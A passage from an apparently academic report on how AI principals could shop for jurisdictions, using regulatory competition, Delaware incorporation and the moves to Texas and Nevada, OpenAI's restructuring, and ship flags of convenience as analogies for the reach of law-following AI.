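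This can lead to four results within a country. The country may not regulate, perhaps because lawmakers think the harm is small or because industry has captured them. Companies may comply and adapt their products. Some may comply while others evade, leaving products that break the rules on sale. Or companies may withdraw, as Google and Meta did from China rather than accept its censorship laws.

Lancieri and colleagues use "evade" for both legal and illegal ways of avoiding a rule, and law-following AI would prevent only the illegal ones. To stop companies from lawfully restructuring around a rule, a government would have to change the rule, and the main way to do that in the model is to extend it abroad.

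When many countries compete at once, Lancieri and colleagues expect one of four worldwide outcomes. In the mildest, countries keep their own rules and tolerate some evasion to avoid conflict. In another, they align their rules through treaties or mutual recognition. One powerful jurisdiction might instead set the standard for everyone, because companies find it cheaper to sell one product worldwide, as Apple did with USB-C chargers after an EU mandate. Finally, each country might insist on its own AI regime, whatever the consequences. Principals would have the most room to choose a law under the first outcome and much less under the last, since an AI approved in one country might not be available in another.

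Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025), the academic version, describes a trade-off. Governments that leave big differences between their rules risk companies exploiting those differences, while governments that wall off their markets risk losing the benefits of scale. The paper suggests that groups of like-minded countries may harmonise their rules, but that conflicting national interests will work against this.

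Governments compete for influence as well as for firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the regulatory models of the EU, China and India as competing products that other countries adopt. The EU exports its rules through global companies, China through infrastructure and the terms that come with it, and India through public digital systems such as its payment network. On this account, a developing country will choose a model mainly by what it costs to adopt, and less by the quality of the rights the model gives people. This competition could spread strict rules or weak ones.

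### The record of 2025 and 2026

The model predicts fragmentation, and the last two years are a first test of that prediction. Governments have loosened some AI laws and tightened others, for many reasons besides firms moving.

The EU's AI Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, the Commission was responding to delays by the bodies that write the technical standards companies need in order to comply. It also wanted to cut administrative costs by up to €5 billion by 2029 across a wider package of digital reforms. The change became law in July 2026 and moved the duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

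Lawmakers had little reason to fear that firms would escape these duties by moving. The AI Act covers systems sold or used in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so a firm that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have to comply if it kept its European customers. Firms could refuse to sell in Europe, and Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple had delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models there, citing legal uncertainty. That may have put some pressure on lawmakers. But the developers of general-purpose models are the firms best placed to withhold a product, and the Act's duties on them had applied since August 2025. Parliament and the national governments also restored some duties that the Commission wanted to drop, and banned AI-generated intimate images of people who had not consented. Lawmakers would be unlikely to add a ban if they were simply racing to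 the bottom.

In the United States the pressure to loosen AI rules came from the federal government. President Trump's order of January 2025 withdrew several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, and Lancieri and colleagues read it as an invitation to companies to move to the United States. Later that year the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December a second order told the Commerce Secretary to identify "onerous" state AI laws and the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many state laws, under a framework that would still let states protect consumers but not regulate the development of AI models.

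If AI companies could easily escape California's laws by moving to Nevada, California would have had to weaken its laws to keep them, and the companies would have had little need for a federal override. The White House has tried hard to override state laws, which suggests that those laws affect companies that cannot or will not move. Supporters of the ten-year ban argued instead that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. Lobbying probably also mattered. Abiri notes that OpenAI and Google both stressed international competition in their March 2025 submissions on the administration's AI plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

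Several states have instead added rules on AI. California passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to take steps to reduce risk, and then SB 947 on automated dismissals. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers. Nearly 40 states considered AI legislation in 2025.

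The employment laws are consistent with the condition for leaving, because they cover workers in the state and an employer can escape them only by moving the jobs. The laws on developers are more surprising, because California regulated the leading AI companies even though it has more of them than any other state and so has the most to lose if they leave. Its lawmakers may have judged that the companies would stay despite the rules because they need the state's engineers and investors.

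This record may be incomplete because competition could also lead lawmakers to write milder bills or abandon them, which is much harder to observe than a repeal. The broader California bill on automated dismissals that failed in 2025 might be an example, but bills fail for many reasons. The United Nations University (UNU) paper *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move their work to laxer countries. It compares them to merchants who docked further along the coast to avoid a king's tax, but names no developer that has moved for this reason.

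Firms' ability to relocate appears to explain little of the loosening so far. The EU's delay had a practical cause, and concern about costs and competitiveness made it easier to accept. Industry interests and fear of China explain more of what the US government did than mobility does.

### Fear of China and the case for lighter rules

Abiri calls the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it assumes a country that deregulates will gain a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation substantially, and being ahead makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so he expects any lead to be brief. He argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that racing without safeguards makes it easier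 for everyone, including rivals, to misuse AI or lose control of it.

Abiri's argument differs from the race to the bottom because he thinks governments are wrong about the payoffs. In the table above, both states were right that each would gain by dropping its rule, and that trapped them. Suppose instead that a state that deregulated alone gained only 1 from its rival, because its lead was so short. It would then get 11 instead of 13, and would do better to keep its rule whatever the other state did. Persuading governments of this would be enough, and they would not need an agreement to stop them undercutting each other.

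Some of Abiri's evidence is weaker than the rest. The closing gap was measured in early 2025, and a gap that closed in a year can open again. Even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI speeds up AI research, since the leading country might use that time to pull further ahead. Abiri also says that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD, citing Dechezlepretre and Sato's review of regulation and innovation. They found that the rules encouraged cleaner technology, but the benefits did not seem large enough to outweigh the costs to the regulated firms.

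Fear of a rival also creates a problem that careful drafting cannot solve. A state can stop a lender from escaping its law by basing the law's reach on where sales happen rather than where servers are. But this does not address the worry that a safety rule will slow the country's own developers while China's carry on. If lawmakers repeal the rule for that reason, a law-following AI will obey the weaker law without its principal having to move anything to another jurisdiction.

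*Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues for lighter rules on the grounds that Western firms spend money and engineers' time on compliance while their state-backed Chinese competitors face no comparable burden at home. Much of its complaint concerns the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law whose strictest duties fall mainly on American companies. China does regulate AI, however. The University of Turku account lists mandatory labels on AI-generated content, expert review of high-risk systems and enforcement campaigns against unregistered services. ITIF also complains that Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom have proposed or adopted frameworks like the EU's, which is hard to reconcile with a general race to the bottom.

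In *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Levine (2025) asks how much innovation is lost because of the hundreds of AI bills that American states and cities have proposed. Such losses are real but hard to see, because nobody can point to a product that a company decided not to build. The think tank R Street warns that large companies could capture safety regulation and use it to keep out smaller competitors. Lancieri and colleagues also worry about capture, but they think the greatest risk is that companies persuade governments everywhere to adopt the same weak rules. A principal would then gain nothing by shopping for a jurisdiction, since the law would be permissive wherever its AI worked.

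An article in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that differences between countries' rules, rather than regulation itself, keep small companies out of some markets. Only large companies can afford to comply with every country's rules. This is a good reason for countries to coordinate, but they would still have to decide how strict the common rules should be.

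## Delaware and the choice of where to incorporate

Changing a company's place of incorporation usually takes only a shareholder vote and some filings, and the business can carry on as before, whereas a lender that moves its software abroad has to rent servers there. Texas Pacific Land owns about 894,000 acres in Texas and has its headquarters, managers and employees there, but it was a Delaware company until November 2026. When it announced its move, Texas Pacific Land (2026) acknowledged that it had no meaningful connection to Delaware apart from its incorporation.

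### The internal affairs rule

Texas Pacific Land could be a Delaware company because of the internal affairs rule, under which the law of the place of incorporation governs relations inside a company. That law determines how shareholders elect directors, which mergers need a vote, what directors owe the company and who may sue them. The usual reason for the rule, which the US Supreme Court gave in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), is that a company might face conflicting demands if several states could regulate these matters. For example, two states might require different procedures for electing the same board.

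Courts could have avoided this conflict by applying the law of the place where a company has its head office, because a head office is much harder to move than a place of incorporation. A company incorporated in Delaware needs a registered agent in the state to receive legal papers, but it needs no office or staff of its own there.

California has tried to limit the rule. Its Corporations Code applies some Californian shareholder protections to unlisted companies that do most of their business in the state and have mostly Californian shareholders, wherever they are incorporated. In 2005 an investor in a Delaware company, Examen, relied on this provision to claim a separate vote that would have let it block a merger. The Delaware Supreme Court held that only Delaware law governed who could vote.

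### What Delaware earns

New Jersey was the first state to make a business of incorporation. In the 1890s its permissive company law attracted the big industrial trusts, and Delaware copied much of that law in 1899. When New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, tightened the rules in 1913, companies moved to Delaware. New Jersey reversed most of the changes within a few years, but the companies did not come back.

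More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. The state had 2.28 million registered business entities at the end of 2025, about two for every resident. They brought the state $2.05 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, mostly through annual taxes, which range from $175 to $250,000 for a corporation. Spotlight Delaware (2026), a local news outlet, puts this at about a third of state revenue, while its *Civics 101 Corporate Franchise Taxes* (2026) gives 25% to 30% of the General Fund, which pays for schools and health care. The money helps Delaware do without a sales tax.

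### A race to the bottom or to the top

William Cary, a Columbia law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, began the modern dispute about Delaware in 1974. He argued that Delaware's legislature and courts had weakened shareholder protections because the state needed to please managers, who chose where to incorporate. Cary called this a race for the bottom and proposed federal minimum standards for large companies.

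Ralph Winter, then a law professor at Yale, argued in 1977 that the stock market would keep states from attracting companies with laws that favoured managers over shareholders. If Delaware law let managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would struggle to raise capital, and a buyer could take one over cheaply, replace its managers and move it to a state with better law. Winter concluded that competition would push states towards the law that shareholders value most.

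In a 1985 article, Roberta Romano explained why Delaware in particular should win the competition for incorporations. A company wants assurance that its state will not turn the law against it later, and Delaware's assurance is credible because the state depends on incorporation taxes. A large state would hardly notice the loss of that revenue. Delaware also has specialist judges and a long record of decided cases, which a rival cannot quickly copy.

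Lucian Bebchuk argued in 1992 that Winter was right about some rules and wrong about others. Managers propose a move to another state, and shareholders can only approve or reject it. Managers have little personal interest in how a company gives notice of a meeting, so states will look for a sensible rule. But managers have a great deal to lose from strict rules on self-dealing or from hostile takeovers, and a small fall in the share price may not deter them from choosing a state that protects them. The anti-takeover laws that many states passed in the 1980s support Bebchuk's argument, and they also weakened the threat of takeover on which Winter had relied. Bebchuk added that states competing for managers and shareholders have little reason to protect others affected by company law, such as creditors.

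Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar questioned in 2002 whether there was a race. Other states earned almost nothing from extra incorporations and made little effort to attract them through measures such as specialist courts. On this view Delaware had hardly any serious competitors, so neither Cary nor Winter had described the market correctly.

### Evidence from company values

Researchers have tried to settle the dispute by looking at what companies are worth. Romano found that share prices rose around the time companies reincorporated, mostly in Delaware. But companies often move just before doing something else, such as a series of acquisitions, and investors may have been reacting to that. Robert Daines (2001) compared companies' market values with the cost of replacing their assets and found that Delaware companies were worth up to 5% more than others between 1981 and 1996. Guhan Subramanian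 (2004) found that the advantage held only for small companies and disappeared after 1996.

The evidence on Nevada, which protects directors from lawsuits more than Delaware does, is also mixed. Michal Barzuza and David Smith found that Nevada companies were 30% to 40% more likely to have to correct their published accounts, but this may be because companies already prone to such errors choose Nevada. Ofer Eldar found no sign that Nevada law lowered the value of companies, and some sign that it raised the value of small ones with few institutional investors.

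There is little evidence on the recent moves beyond an anonymous website, Reincorporation Tracker. Its *Cross-firm empirical evidence* examined 47 firms and found no measurable share-price reaction. A sample of that size could easily miss a small effect.

All these studies measure how shareholders fare. A company's shares could well rise if it cut costs in ways that harmed its workers or neighbours, so even proof of a race to the top in Winter's sense would not show whether the public had gained.

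### The moves to Texas and Nevada

In January 2024 the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, cancelled a $56 billion pay package that Tesla had granted Elon Musk. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas, and Musk urged other companies never to incorporate in Delaware. A few weeks after the pay ruling, another judge of the court struck down much of an agreement that gave the founder of the investment bank Moelis a veto over many board decisions. In a case about the dating company Match Group, the Delaware Supreme Court then widened judges' review of deals between companies and their controlling shareholders.

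Delaware's legislature responded in March 2025 with a statute known as SB 21. It shields directors and controlling shareholders from damages if a deal goes through an approved procedure (Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*). For most deals, approval by either an informed committee of disinterested directors or a vote of the disinterested shareholders is enough, whereas controllers previously needed both to escape close review. *The U.S. Reincorporation Race*, by ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, calls the change an explicit attempt to prevent departures that threatened state revenue. Critics named it the "Billionaire's Bill", according to Husch Blackwell's *DEXIT*.

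Shareholders challenged SB 21 under the state constitution. On 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, including its application to claims that arose before it passed (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). The same court had restored Musk's pay package two months earlier.

Texas and Nevada were meanwhile changing their own laws, so Kahan and Kamar's 2002 description no longer fits. Texas opened a specialist business court in September 2024. A 2025 statute lets Texas companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) describes an early test, in which a holder of 100 Southwest Airlines shares sued over the end of the airline's free baggage policy. A federal court dismissed the case because of the 3% threshold.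 Nevada also strengthened its protection of directors in 2025. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited that protection, and less certainty about how Delaware's judges would rule, among its reasons for moving its main business to Nevada.

LexBlog's *July Reincorporation Update* (2026) lists 43 announced moves by 8 July 2026, of which 32 were out of Delaware and five were into it. Sixteen of the companies leaving Delaware were moving to Texas, where eleven already had their main office. Another thirteen were moving to Nevada, where none had its main office. Daily Journal's *The Race for Corporate America* counts 29 announced moves to the two states by about July, compared with 36 in all of 2025, so the pace has increased.

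Some of these moves failed. The aircraft maker Archer Aviation won 81% of the votes cast but needed a majority of all shares, and too many shareholders did not vote. At Dell, Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake held enough votes to approve the move to Texas by themselves. According to the law firm Foley, most companies that proposed to move between January 2024 and March 2026 had a founder in charge or a controlling shareholder. This fits Bebchuk's account fairly well, since the people who gain most from weaker duties could often decide the vote.

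Delaware has lost little so far. If all 32 companies on the list had paid the maximum tax and all had left, the state would have lost $8 million a year, about 0.4% of its income from business entities. New corporations there rose by 28% in 2025, to 74,716, and Verstein's *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* (2026) finds that Delaware also gained relative to other states. Its share of large companies going public fell to 77% in 2025 from over 80% in the three years before, according to Akin's *Is It Time to DExit?*. Delaware rewrote its law mainly because it feared what might follow, and the condition for leaving in the previous section does not account for that fear. A legislature that depends on one industry may act after only a few companies leave.

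### Centros and the European version

Many European countries traditionally applied the company law of the place where a firm had its real head office, which made it hard for any one country to attract incorporations as Delaware does. In the 1990s a Danish couple registered a company called Centros in England, where private companies needed no minimum capital, while Denmark required 200,000 kroner. Centros never traded in England, and when it applied to open a branch in Denmark to do its business there, the Danish authorities refused, saying it was avoiding the capital rule.

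In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark had to register the Danish branch of Centros, a company incorporated in Britain. EU law gives companies the freedom to set up in other member states. The court held that choosing the state with the least restrictive company law was not in itself an abuse of that freedom, though Denmark could still act against fraud. Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner counted more than 67,000 private companies that people from other EU countries set up in Britain between 2002 and 2005. Germany responded in 2008 by creating a type of company that needs only one euro of capital.

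Founders who incorporated in one EU country to do business in another could not choose all the law that applied to their companies. In *Kornhaas* (2015), the European Court of Justice allowed Germany to apply its insolvency law to the director of an English company that had done its business in Germany. German creditors could therefore regain through insolvency law some of the protection that company law no longer gave them.

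### What a new state of incorporation changes

Reincorporating changes the law on who controls a company, what its directors owe it and who can enforce those duties. It doesn't change the laws on how the company treats outsiders, such as those on wages, pollution, fraud and lending. The Nevada firm with the Sacramento warehouse, for example, would still have to obey California's rule on dismissals.

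Company law includes a few protections for outsiders, which a company can escape by incorporating elsewhere. Minimum capital rules, like Denmark's, protect creditors. American courts usually apply the law of the place of incorporation when a victim tries to make a company's owners pay for what the company did. In Germany, workers elect half the supervisory board of a company with more than 2,000 employees, but the statute covers only German types of company, so a firm can avoid it by incorporating abroad. A law-following AI would have no reason to object to this loss of collective human control.

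Company law also affects whether a firm obeys other laws. In a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy, Delaware's Court of Chancery explained that directors who knowingly make a company break the law breach their duty to it, even if the crime is profitable. A board that used AI henchmen to break the law for profit would probably breach this duty too. Nevada also holds directors liable for knowing violations, so moving there would not excuse them. But somebody has to bring the case, and at a Texas company worth $100 billion that had adopted the 3% ownership threshold, a shareholder would need $3 billion in shares to sue on the company's behalf.

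### OpenAI and its two attorneys general

Control of a company matters most when it is a frontier provider, one of the few that build and sell access to the most capable models, because its directors also decide how those models treat the law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a for-profit business that the nonprofit controlled, and in 2024 it proposed to end that control. It dropped this part of the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and in October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan.

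The two attorneys general had authority over OpenAI on different grounds. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites state law that extends this supervision to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

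Under the agreements, the nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the new for-profit company. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The effect of these powers depends on whether the nonprofit uses them. Weissman, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* argues that the new safeguards are weaker than the nonprofit's former control, at least on paper.

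In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if opposition blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. Moving its headquarters to Texas would not have ended the California attorney general's power while the nonprofit still had business or assets in the state, and it would not have affected Delaware's power. Reincorporating the nonprofit in Nevada could have affected Delaware's power but not California's, which did not depend on where the nonprofit was incorporated.

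Talk of leaving might still have helped OpenAI in the negotiations. The memorandum notes that the company generates thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit for California. It also commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state, subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a move, which gives him time to respond but no veto. OpenAI's other commitments would survive a move, because the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute about it.

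## Flags of convenience and the control of ships in port

Reincorporating changes little beyond the law governing a company's directors and shareholders, but registering a ship in another country changes much more of the law that applies to it. A merchant ship's flag state is the country that registers it, and on the high seas only that state has authority over the ship, with a few exceptions such as piracy. The flag state's law sets the size of the crew, their hours of work and their protection if they fall ill. The flag state also certifies that the ship is safe, though it usually leaves the surveys to a private company that the shipowner chooses and pays. Critics use the term "flag of convenience" when a ship's owners have little real connection to its flag state.

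### How open registries began

Many countries once registered only ships owned by their citizens, and often required a national crew. In 1922 an American company moved two passenger liners, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, to Panama's register so it could serve alcohol on board during Prohibition. Panama opened its register to foreign owners generally in 1925, and American owners used it to avoid US rules on wages and crews. Liberia followed in 1948 with a scheme promoted by Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State. Private companies in Virginia now run the registers of Liberia and the Marshall Islands. Like Delaware, these states earn fees from users of their law, most of whom are based elsewhere.

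At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia could carry 447 million tons, those in Panama 350 million and those in the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Together, these ships accounted for about 45% of the world's capacity of 2.5 billion tons. The largest shipowning countries are Greece, China and Japan. At the start of 2025, foreign-flagged ships accounted for 70% of the world's capacity and 88% of the capacity that Greek owners controlled, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

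The condition for leaving is C > M + L. For ships, M is small because registering abroad costs little, and L is close to zero because a ship under a Panamanian flag can sell its services in the same ports as before. Almost any saving on crew, tax or safety (C) is therefore enough to justify the move.

### The genuine link

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea appears to forbid flags of convenience. Article 91 lets every state set its own conditions for registering ships but adds that there "must exist a genuine link" between the ship and the state. It does not define the link or specify what happens without one.

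The *Saiga* case showed how little the phrase "genuine link" achieves. The *Saiga* was a small tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. It had a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager, a Swiss charterer, a Ukrainian crew and the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Guinea arrested the ship in 1997 and argued that it did not have to recognise the flag, because the ship had no genuine link with Saint Vincent. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which the convention created, rejected the argument in *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999). It held that the requirement exists to make flag states supervise their ships properly, and does not let other states challenge a registration. Guinea-Bissau later complained that neither the owner nor the crew of another tanker, the *Virginia G*, came from Panama, its flag state, and the tribunal rejected that argument too. Treves, a judge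 of the tribunal, observed that all but two of the cases it had decided by then involved ships that had changed flag or flew flags of convenience.

The tribunal had good reason for its reading, since a coastal state could otherwise ignore any flag whose link it found too weak and seize most of the world's merchant fleet. But the reading left the flag state as the only judge of its own supervision. A 1986 UN treaty would have defined the link by requiring the flag state's nationals to have a part in owning or crewing its ships. It never took effect because too few states ratified it.

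### Inspecting ships whatever their flag

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. France could do little about Liberian supervision, but a foreign ship in a French port is on French territory. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), agreeing to inspect foreign ships that called at their ports and share the results. The Paris MoU now has 27 active members, including Canada. Russia's membership has been suspended since 2022.

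Inspectors apply international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions equally to all ships, including those from states that never ratified the conventions. They choose ships by a risk profile based on the ship's type, age, flag, operator and past defects. They inspect high-risk ships about every six months and low-risk ships every two to three years. An inspector who finds a serious defect can detain the ship until the owner repairs it, and the owner loses earnings in the meantime. Every port in the region can refuse entry to ships that collect too many detentions or don't go to the repair yard.

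In 2025 the members of the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 inspections, found defects in 60% of them and detained ships in 688 cases (4.18%), according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They also banned 19 ships. Fire safety was the most common problem.

The Paris MoU publishes a white, a grey and a black list of flags, based on detentions over three years. It treats a detention rate of 7% as the yardstick and allows for chance. If a flag had N inspections, the two limits are

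0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

Panama had 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections between 2023 and 2025. This put it on the white list, for which its limit was 369. More than 433 would have put it on the black list, and anything in between on the grey list. Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, when the limit for avoiding the black list was 15. The standard is generous, since Panama made the white list with a detention rate of 5.9%, well above average.

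The lists matter to registries because a ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. An owner who picks a poorly rated flag can therefore expect more inspections and delays. This makes the loosest registers more expensive to use and gives the larger ones a selling point. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) attributes the growth of the leading registries partly to their white-list standing.

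Panama shows how this can work. According to Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, the registry found that ships more than 15 years old accounted for over 70% of its detentions, and it introduced age limits. It also removed tankers that had carried Iranian oil. Its fleet shrank by 1.9% while Panama was still on the grey list, but Panama moved up to the white list that took effect in July 2026. The new rules probably explain only part of the improvement, because the latest list no longer counts 2022, the year with the highest detention rate of the past decade.

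### Whether standards rose

Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied about 4,000 Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and estimated that an inspection reduced the number of defects found at the next one by 63%. Such estimates are hard to get right because inspectors tend to visit ships in poor condition, some of which would have been repaired anyway. Fewer defects also may not mean that a ship is run better, since fixing the defects an inspector listed is easier than running a ship well.

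The earlier figures below come from Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Issues Report on Port State Control*, and the later ones are totals of the flag-by-flag counts in the latest annual report. They leave out flags with too few inspections to rank.

| List | Share of inspections, 2013 | Detention rate, 2013 | Share of inspections, 2023–2025 | Detention rate, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88% | 2.8% | 92% | 3.2% |
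| Grey | 5% | 7.6% | 3% | 6.0% |
| Black | 7% | 13.0% | 5% | 16.4% |

Ships under black-listed flags now make up a smaller share of inspections in the region, which fits the idea that port control discourages use of the worst flags. But the ships that still use them have become worse, or inspectors have become better at finding their faults. The overall detention rate has not improved either. It was 3.0% in 2019 and has risen in each of the last two years, and the Paris MoU could not attribute the rise to any one cause.

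A flag of convenience is only a rough guide to a ship's condition. In 2025 inspectors detained ships in 3.3% of inspections under the Marshall Islands flag, compared with 3.6% for Greece, 2.8% for Germany and 1.6% for Denmark. Liberia's rate was 4.7% and Panama's 5.4%, while Cameroon's was 34.3%, Tanzania's 28.2% and the Comoros's 23.6%. Some of the difference reflects the kind of ship each flag attracts, since general cargo ships had a detention rate of 6.8% and container ships only 2.0%. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, an association of shipowners, gave each of the five largest open registers at most one bad mark on 19 measures. Competition among registries thus produced a large group with ordinary standards and a small group with very poor ones.

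Port control has done less for crews. Owners who run out of money sometimes abandon a ship, leaving the crew on board without pay and occasionally without food. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a union body, counted 3,133 abandoned seafarers on 312 ships in 2024, mostly under flags it classes as flags of convenience. Since 2017 an international convention has required owners to carry insurance for up to four months' wages and the journey home. Paris MoU inspectors checked contracts and wages on 3,863 ships in the autumn of 2024 and detained only 30 because of problems with them. The low number of detentions is encouraging for ships that trade with Europe, but the Middle East has the most abandonments.

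### Ships that never call

An owner who dislikes inspections can switch to another flag, although a poor record will follow the ship. The owner can also trade where inspectors are less strict. Eight other regional agreements and the US Coast Guard cover most of the world's coasts, but not all to the same standard. The owners who cause the most concern now have their ships sail past the strict ports without stopping.

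Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and much of it now moves on a "shadow fleet", which also carries oil from other sanctioned countries. UNCTAD describes these ships as mainly older tankers with unclear owners, poor maintenance and no proper insurance. By May 2025 about 3% of the world's tonnage was under EU, British or American sanctions. The average time sanctioned ships took to change flags halved in 2025. Some small registers grew quickly, reportedly because they accepted these ships.

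Tankers from Russia's Baltic ports pass Finland, Denmark and Germany on their way to Asia. If they don't call at a port there, they fall outside the regular inspection system, as the Paris MoU acknowledges. If one of them sank, the nearest coastal state might have to pay for the clean-up.

On 25 December 2024 the *Eagle S*, a tanker under the Cook Islands flag, damaged a power cable and several telecoms cables between Finland and Estonia, apparently by dragging its anchor. Finnish police boarded it and brought it into Finnish waters, which allowed inspectors to detain it for the 32 defects they found. But in October 2025 a Helsinki district court dismissed the criminal case against the captain and two officers. It ruled that the damage had happened outside Finland's territorial waters and that, under the law of the sea, only the flag state or the defendants' own countries could prosecute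 them.

*From flags of convenience to flags of deceit* proposes a stronger response. It distinguishes states that cannot supervise their ships from "flags of deceit", which knowingly enable shadow fleet ships to operate, and argues that other states may refuse to recognise the latter. This would give the genuine link some of the force that the tribunal denied it, though coastal states could misuse this power. The question is easier when a ship's registration is forged, because a ship without a nationality has no flag state to protect it and any navy may board it. The IMO is preparing guidelines on registration, but UNCTAD notes that they will not be binding.

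### Servers as flags, markets as ports

For an AI service, the state that hosts the servers resembles the flag state, since the principal can choose it cheaply. The state where the customers live resembles the port state. The history of shipping suggests that inspecting ships where their owners want to do business works much better than trying to stop owners from choosing a flag. It also shows that a group of states can start inspections without the rest of the world, provided that owners would lose too much business by avoiding their ports.

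A tanker has to enter Rotterdam's port to deliver its oil there, so inspectors can board it. A lender that has moved its software to State B, however, can sell loans in State A while its servers, logs and staff stay in B. Officials in A could send in test applications, identical except for the applicant's name. This would uncover some kinds of discrimination, but not whether a human had reviewed each decision, as A's law requires.

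Detention is also harder to apply to an AI lender. A detained ship is worth millions, and its owner loses money every day it is held. State A could order internet providers to block the lender's website, but customers can get round a block. State A has more power over things the lender needs there, such as a bank account, a licence or a local subsidiary, and laws that make market access conditional on compliance rely on that power. Port inspectors also had the advantage of enforcing conventions that most shipping states had already accepted, while no comparable agreement sets out what an AI lender must do.

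The white list may be easier to adapt. State A could certify whole host states that have a good record of supervising their services, and inspect services from those states less often. Host states would then have a reason to compete on reputation, as Panama did. But A would need enough inspections to tell good hosts from bad ones, which is difficult when the servers, unlike ships, never enter its territory.

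The closest counterpart to the shadow fleet is an AI service that affects people in A without selling anything there. A firm in B might use AI agents to spread false rumours about a bank in A. The firm has no customers in A to lose and no property there to seize. A law-following AI would be most useful here, because it needs no inspector. It would refuse to spread the rumours if it applied the law of the place where the affected people live, but if it applied the law of the place where its server is located, B's law would govern, as the flag state's law does at sea.

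The owner of a sanctioned tanker might also ask a law-following AI agent for help. The agent should refuse to forge a registration certificate, or to hide a cargo by switching off the transponder that reports the ship's position. It would have much less reason to refuse to move the ship to another register willing to take it. EU sanctions bind EU companies and citizens and anyone doing business in the EU, so if the owner, the flag state and the buyer are all elsewhere, the voyage may break no law that the agent has to follow.

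## Moving AI work from one country to another

An AI job can be in several countries at once, unlike a merchant ship, which has one flag and can be in only one port at a time. When a lender's AI agent scores a loan application, the chips may be in Malaysia, the company running the agent in Ireland and the applicant in Ohio. A state's law could apply based on any of these locations, and some of them can be changed much faster than others.

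### What has to be somewhere

An AI job needs chips, a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), data to work on, an operator, and usually a customer who receives the result.

| What the job needs | How it moves | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Ship them, or rent others abroad | Weeks to ship, often years to build a data centre, minutes to rent |
| Parameters | Copy them over a network | Hours |
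| Data | Copy it, or carry it on drives | Under a second for a loan application, days for a training set |
| Operator | Register a subsidiary, or move the staff | Days for the subsidiary, months for the staff |
| Customer | Rarely moves to suit the seller | Does not apply |

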